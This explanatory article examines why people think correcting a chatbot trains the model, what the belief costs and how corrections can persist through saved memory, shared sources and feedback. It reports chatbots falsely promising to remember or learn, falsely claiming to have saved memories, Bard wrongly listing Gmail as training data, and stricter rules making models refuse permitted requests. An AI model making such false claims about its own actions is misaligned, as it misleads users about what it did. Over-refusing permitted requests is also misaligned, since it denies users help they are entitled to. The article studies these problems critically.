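Such a survey would not have to be unusually large. For a simple random sample, the number of people needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e*, at the 95% level, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

For a margin of error of 3 percentage points, *n* is largest when *p* = 0.5, at about 1,070. Each memory question would go to only half the respondents, so the survey would need about 2,140 chatbot users. If half of all adults use chatbots, that requires a sample of roughly 4,300 adults, or somewhat more to allow for weighting. The Pew survey of February 2026 had 5,119 respondents, so adding a few questions to a survey of that size would probably be enough.

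## Why people hold the belief, what it costs and how to make a correction last

Nobody seems to have tested why people believe that correcting a chatbot teaches the underlying model. The likely causes are that chatbots improve within a chat, companies talk about learning from conversations, and some chatbots promise to remember. The evidence that any of these produces the belief comes mostly from the accounts of a few individuals.

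### Improvement within a chat

When a user says that the library is closed on Sundays, the chatbot's next answers usually take this into account. At least two people have described drawing the wrong conclusion from this kind of change, one in an interview, where she said she thought ChatGPT was adapting to her, and the other in an essay about ChatGPT's medical wording. This visible change is probably the best-supported cause of the belief, though two cases can't show how many people reason this way.

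People have made a similar assumption about older tools. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on program synthesisers, which generate code from a user's specification. Some users had a "monotonicity belief", meaning they expected that more information would always improve the result. A chatbot user with the same assumption would expect every correction to help.

Experience often doesn't change this belief, because users see that the old error has returned only if they ask the question again in a new chat. O'Brien and colleagues saw few people repeat a prompt in the chat logs they first sampled. Someone who corrects the chatbot about the library's hours, gets the right answer and never asks again has seen only evidence that seems to support the belief.

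### How companies describe their products

In November 2023 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of what seemed to be a trial setting in ChatGPT, labelled "Learn from your chats". According to *"Learn from your chats" ChatGPT feature preview* (Willison, 2023), the text below the label said that the user's main GPT would "continually improve as you chat". The examples were "I move to SF in two weeks", "Always code in Python" and "Forget everything about my last project". A product can do all of this by saving and deleting notes, but a user who read only the label could reasonably have thought the model itself was learning. OpenAI had not announced the setting, so probably few people saw it.

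OpenAI's general statement about training reached more people. In 2023 the company wrote that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user disables training. Willison at first assumed this meant looking for trends or using the rating buttons, but he couldn't confirm it. The statement omits when the training happens and how much one conversation counts. A reader who doesn't know that training happens later, on a huge collection of data, could easily think ChatGPT improves during the chat. The name of the current setting, "Improve the model for everyone", omits the same details.

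The wording is well documented, but there is little evidence about how it affects users. There seem to be no studies of what people think these phrases mean.

### Promises to remember

A chatbot that answers a correction with "I'll remember that" gives the user a much more direct reason to hold the belief. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT-4 and the Illusion of Learning*, describes a user who repeatedly asked ChatGPT to say so when it couldn't open a linked document. ChatGPT replied with reassurances such as "I'm learning from this feedback" and then repeated the mistake. This is one person's experience, and because the user had ChatGPT write the article, its explanation of how ChatGPT works is no more reliable than ChatGPT's promises to learn.

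Tim Boucher had a similar experience with Claude in 2023, around the time of version 2. Claude wrote, "I will keep using such critiques and feedback to guide my development." He asked Anthropic about this, and a support agent explained that Claude could adapt to what was in its context window, but this did not change the whole model. The agent added that Anthropic did not train on users' conversations by default.

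Anthropic has since changed that policy for personal accounts, so Claude's sentence would be less clearly false today. But Claude still could not keep that promise, because Anthropic decides which chats to use in training.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often models make such promises. They define an empty commitment as a promise to act later that neither the chatbot's tools nor its surrounding software can carry out. They gave four small open-weight models 293 requests for something to happen after the current reply, such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." In the simplest setup, the models had no tools or lasting memory, and their instructions did not mention this.

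As general assistants, the models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of their replies. The rate for requests to remember something was 82%, averaged over that role and a customer-service role.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Another model judged the replies, and when people checked a sample, they disagreed with about three in ten of the failures it had flagged. Tang and colleagues calculate that the overall rate would be at least 31.5% even if all such disagreements were false alarms. They also wrote almost all the memory requests themselves. A user who says only that the library is closed on Sundays hasn't asked the chatbot to remember anything, so false promises may be less common after ordinary corrections.

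Empty promises are also much less common in a leading model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies in the same setup, although it was judging itself. In ordinary chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, empty promises were rare, at roughly 0.4 per 1,000 replies after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. Users of those chatbots seldom asked for anything to happen later. A false promise convincingly explains why someone who received one holds the belief, but many other believers may never have received one.

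### The comparison with human learning

Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, blame the belief on the word "learning". People know from experience what it is to make a mistake, remember it and act differently next time. If a visitor corrected a librarian about Sunday hours, the librarian would normally still know the right answer a week later, and it is natural to expect the same of a chatbot that converses like a person. Riemer and Peter say that many people they talk to are surprised to hear that ChatGPT doesn't learn this way. They also point out that academic papers, and chatbots themselves, describe AI systems as learning.

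Some indirect evidence suggests that people think of chatbots in human terms. In a survey of 300 people in the United States, reported by Futurism, about two-thirds seemed to think that ChatGPT was conscious to some degree, and frequent users were more likely to think so. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found in an experiment that describing language models as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. People who credit a chatbot with a mind may expect it to learn as a person does, but neither result concerns corrections.

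Experience with other software could matter just as much. Riemer and Peter give Netflix's recommendations as an example of a system that does learn while people use it. Someone used to recommendations that adapt to them could expect ChatGPT to adapt too, without thinking of it as human.

### Chance and new versions

A correct answer in a new chat can look like the result of an earlier correction when it is only luck. Suppose a model with no memory gives the right library hours 30% of the time, and 1,000 people ask about them on Monday and again on Tuesday.

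| Monday's answer | People | Right on Tuesday | Wrong on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the user corrects it | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| Right | 300 | 90 | 210 |

The model is as accurate on Tuesday as on Monday, with 300 right answers each day. But 210 people corrected it and then saw it get the answer right. Another 210 saw it go from right to wrong, but they had never corrected it, so they had no reason to connect the change with their own actions. People correct only wrong answers, which can't become less right, so any change they notice will tend to look like progress.

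An unnoticed change of model version could have the same effect. If the new version happens to give the correct hours for the library, every correction users made to the old one will seem to have worked.

This cause is plausible on mathematical grounds, but there is little direct evidence for it. O'Brien and colleagues considered whether random variation surprised users, but they had too few repeated prompts to see clear signs of it. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) describes an experiment based on the hypothesis that people who see a single, definitive-looking answer, and not how much answers vary, will think the model is more certain and more human than it is. Someone who saw five different answers to the library question at once would be less likely to think Monday's correction had caused Tuesday's answer.

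### What the belief costs

The best-documented harm is wasted effort. Willison described people who spent weeks pasting text into ChatGPT, and the forum user gave the same instruction repeatedly. Boucher complained that Claude had misled him into thinking he should spend time trying to influence it. Nobody has estimated how many hours people lose this way.

Some users also lose trust in the product. Boucher decided he could not recommend Claude for work where accuracy mattered. The false promise bothered him at least as much as the model's inability to learn.

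Some people also refuse to use chatbots out of needless caution about privacy, because they think the model will absorb whatever they type. Chatbots can encourage this fear by producing false statements about themselves. In March 2023 a user received a reply from Google's chatbot Bard that listed Gmail as part of its training data. Google firmly denied this. Willison thought it was easy to see why the reply alarmed people.

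Trusting a chatbot too much after correcting it could plausibly cause harm, though this hasn't been documented. A user who thinks the chatbot has learned the library's hours may not check them before the next visit. At worst this means a wasted trip, but the stakes are higher in medicine. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes a hypothetical user with favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The condition is already in the chatbot's memory, but when the user describes a likely bladder infection, they still have to object, "I told you I have favism; I cannot take it." A user who assumed that this second reminder had settled the matter might not check the chatbot's next suggestion.

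The belief could also stop people from reporting errors to someone who can fix them. A user who thinks the chatbot has learned the library's correct hours has no obvious reason to press thumbs-down or to tell the library that an old leaflet is still on its website. Other people would then keep getting the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### The opposite mistake

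Someone who learns that the model is stateless can wrongly conclude that nothing they type is stored. This mistake could do more harm than the original belief, because it may lead them to share things they would otherwise keep private.

Stored chats are a risk even if no model trains on them. Willison points out that an attacker might exploit a security flaw, or an employee might look at logs without permission. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Turning off training would not have prevented this.

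Zhang and colleagues interviewed young people in China, some of whom believed that a chatbot's memory lasts for only one conversation and so started a new chat to "reset" a chatbot that was stuck on a flawed instruction. This works if the instruction is only in the old chat. If the product has saved it as a note, the software may insert it into the new chat too.

### How to make a correction last

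The right method depends on who should get the better answer.

| Who should benefit | What to do | What it can do | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, in this chat | State the corrected fact in full | Put the fact in the model's input at once | That the fact will survive in a very long chat |
| The user, in later chats | Save the fact, read the note and test it in a new chat | Make the fact available across one account | That the software will retrieve it every time, or that the model will use it |
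| A team | Put the fact in shared instructions and correct the source document | Give everyone in the shared project the same information | That it will apply outside the project |
| Everyone | Correct the public source and report the error to the provider | Give web searches, and perhaps later models, better information | That any chatbot will change its answer, or when |

Within a single chat, a complete statement such as "The town library is closed on Sundays and open on every other day" works better than "That's wrong" because it makes the user's meaning clear. If the app lets users edit earlier messages, it is usually better to add the fact to the original question and have the chatbot answer again. This removes the wrong answer from the conversation that the model continues. In a long chat, it helps to repeat the fact before asking for anything that depends on it.

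To make a correction last into later chats, a user can explicitly ask the product to remember it. *MindMemOS* (2026), which proposes a memory system for AI agents, notes that people often correct an agent without asking it to update its memory. A product may treat such a correction as relevant only to the current task.

The next step is to open the memory settings and read what the product saved, because a reply confirming the save may be false. When Tang and colleagues gave the four small models a working memory tool, 10.4% of the replies included a claim to have saved a preference when the model had not used the tool.

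The note may also be wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) checked the stored memories of two AI agents for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information 86–100% of the time. If a chatbot suggested that the library might open on Sundays in summer and the user ignored the suggestion, a similar system could record it as a fact.

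Finally, the user should test the note by asking about the library in a new chat without mentioning Sundays. One right answer is weak evidence, because the model might have given it without the note. If the model would be right with probability *p* without the note, it would give *n* right answers in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, that is 30% for one answer, 2.7% for three and about 0.2% for five. It helps to vary the question, for example by asking "Could I return my books this weekend?" The user should also ask a few times with memory off to see what the model says without the note.

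If the product has saved something false, the user should edit the note rather than just take the claim back in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested both methods on users' claims that agents had saved. Two messages aimed at the stored notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation, cutting the rate of later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one case and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. But about three-quarters of the claims were still in the notes afterwards, so users should check the memory page to see whether the note has changed. One strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as two rounds of editing.

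Saved memories usually belong to one account, so a team needs the correction somewhere all its members share, such as a project's standing instructions. If the chatbot took the wrong hours from a shared leaflet, someone should correct the leaflet too, or the model may receive two conflicting statements.

When a user corrects a summary in the academic search tool described in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), the tool stores the new wording and its source for that workspace. Each time it regenerates the summary, it adds the correction to the prompt with an instruction to use the new wording exactly and leave out the old. The user doesn't have to enter the correction again, and the model's weights never change. A mistaken or outdated correction would persist in the same way, so a team should record who added each correction and when to check it again.

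Correcting the public source is often the most useful way to fix the answer for everyone. The library can update its website, and anyone can ask a map service or local directory to change its listing. Chatbots that search the web may then find the right hours quickly, whichever company runs them. The correction also helps people who don't use chatbots. A chatbot may still get the hours wrong if it doesn't search or if it finds another page with the old hours.

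The user can also press thumbs-down and write a comment that gives the correct fact and a way to check it, such as "The town library in [name of town] is closed on Sundays; see the opening hours on its website." A comment that only says "Wrong" is of little use to a reviewer. Because the provider may take the whole conversation with the rating, it is safer to ask the question again in a new chat with nothing private in it and rate the answer there. With Gemini this may not be enough, since Google can also collect other recent chats when activity is off. No provider promises that a report will change the next model's answer.

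### What a chatbot should say when someone corrects it

A truthful reply would distinguish between using a fact now and remembering it later. With memory off, the chatbot could say:

*Thanks. I'll go by Sunday closing in this chat, though I haven't checked it. I can't carry it into a new chat, and it won't change the answers other people get now. If the library's website is out of date, it's worth telling the library.*

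If the product has saved a note, the second and third sentences should change: *I've saved a note that the town library is closed on Sundays. You can read or delete it in your memory settings. It applies only to your account.* The chatbot should say this only after the software confirms the save.

Users would soon tire of such a long reply after every small correction. For a spelling mistake, "You're right, I've fixed it" is enough. The longer reply is useful when someone asks the chatbot to remember something or seems to be correcting it for other people's benefit.

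Anthropic has used a similar explanation. Willison found that Claude 4's standing instructions had Claude tell dissatisfied users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation" and mention the thumbs-down button. A September 2025 version on Anthropic's *system prompts* page still mentions the button but not the inability to learn. Anthropic's reason for the change isn't clear, but the old sentence would now mislead anyone who has memory on, because Claude can retain a correction in a note. A fixed sentence can't be right for every account, so the model needs information from the product about which features are on.

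Tang and colleagues tested whether such information helps. On requests to remember something, with no memory available, the small models failed at these rates:

| What the researchers did | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Gave no information about memory | 82% |
| Stated the facts, including "You do not remember past conversations" | 56% |
| Added firm rules against promising later action | 28% |
| Checked each reply and had the model rewrite those that failed | 14% |

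Even when their instructions stated that they had no memory, the models failed in more than half of these replies. Checking the reply worked best, but it requires another model to read every answer. The stricter methods can also make a chatbot refuse requests it could carry out. When the models did have a scheduling tool, the firm rules raised the share of requests they wrongly refused by 8.8 percentage points.

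### Labels that show where a correction went

The product's interface could give this information more reliably than the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that chatbots often respond as if they had abilities they lack, and concluded that information about a tool's capabilities should also appear outside the conversation.

After a correction, the app could show a short label, such as "Used in this chat only", "Saved to your account" or "Sent as feedback". The software that stores corrections would produce the label, so "Saved" would appear only if the save had succeeded. Selecting the label should show the exact text, so that the user can check whether the product saved what they meant.

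ChatGPT and Gemini already mark some answers that draw on saved information. These marks identify the source of an answer, but someone who has just corrected the chatbot wants to know what will happen to the correction.

The app could also ask, "Use this in later chats?" *MindMemOS* describes a more automatic approach, in which software finds corrections in what users say to an agent and sorts them by how long they should last. It doesn't store those that matter only for the current task, stores others with the conditions under which they apply, and keeps lasting facts for general use. Users wouldn't have to ask for a correction to be saved, but the software would sometimes make mistakes. Asking before saving would be slower but would let users catch them. Either way, Lin recommends that memory be explicit and open to inspection.

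### Whether teaching helps

Riemer and Peter's explanation is short enough to use in a class. They explain that ChatGPT learns during training but not at run time, and point out that the P in GPT stands for "pre-trained". A user therefore can't correct the model for other people. They recommend that users focus on writing better prompts and always check the answers.

One part of their article could encourage the opposite mistake. The article tells readers not to be surprised that ChatGPT doesn't remember facts they give it, although it also explains that products can store information about a user outside the model. A reader who remembers only the first point might think every new chat starts with nothing. Teachers could avoid this by explaining the weights and saved memory together, using one correction as an example.

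Teaching people about language models may change how they rate their own knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a model in training, while a control group of 133 did something else. The role-play group then reported higher AI literacy, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But people who feel better informed don't necessarily understand what happens to a correction. Trust in AI fell in both groups, so the role-play may not have caused the drop.

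*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* tested comprehension more directly. Some participants received an explanation of how language models work and then answered questions about attention, how a model chooses the next word and how it generates text. One question was whether models "need a lot of data in order to learn". The right answer is "true", but someone who believes that users supply the data by chatting could also choose it.

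No published experiment seems to have tested whether an explanation changes the belief that corrections teach the model. Researchers could randomly assign chatbot users to read either Riemer and Peter's article or an unrelated text, then ask them a few weeks later who benefits from a correction. A good explanation should make people less likely to think a correction helps a stranger, but no less likely to think it helps the same user in a new chat with memory on.
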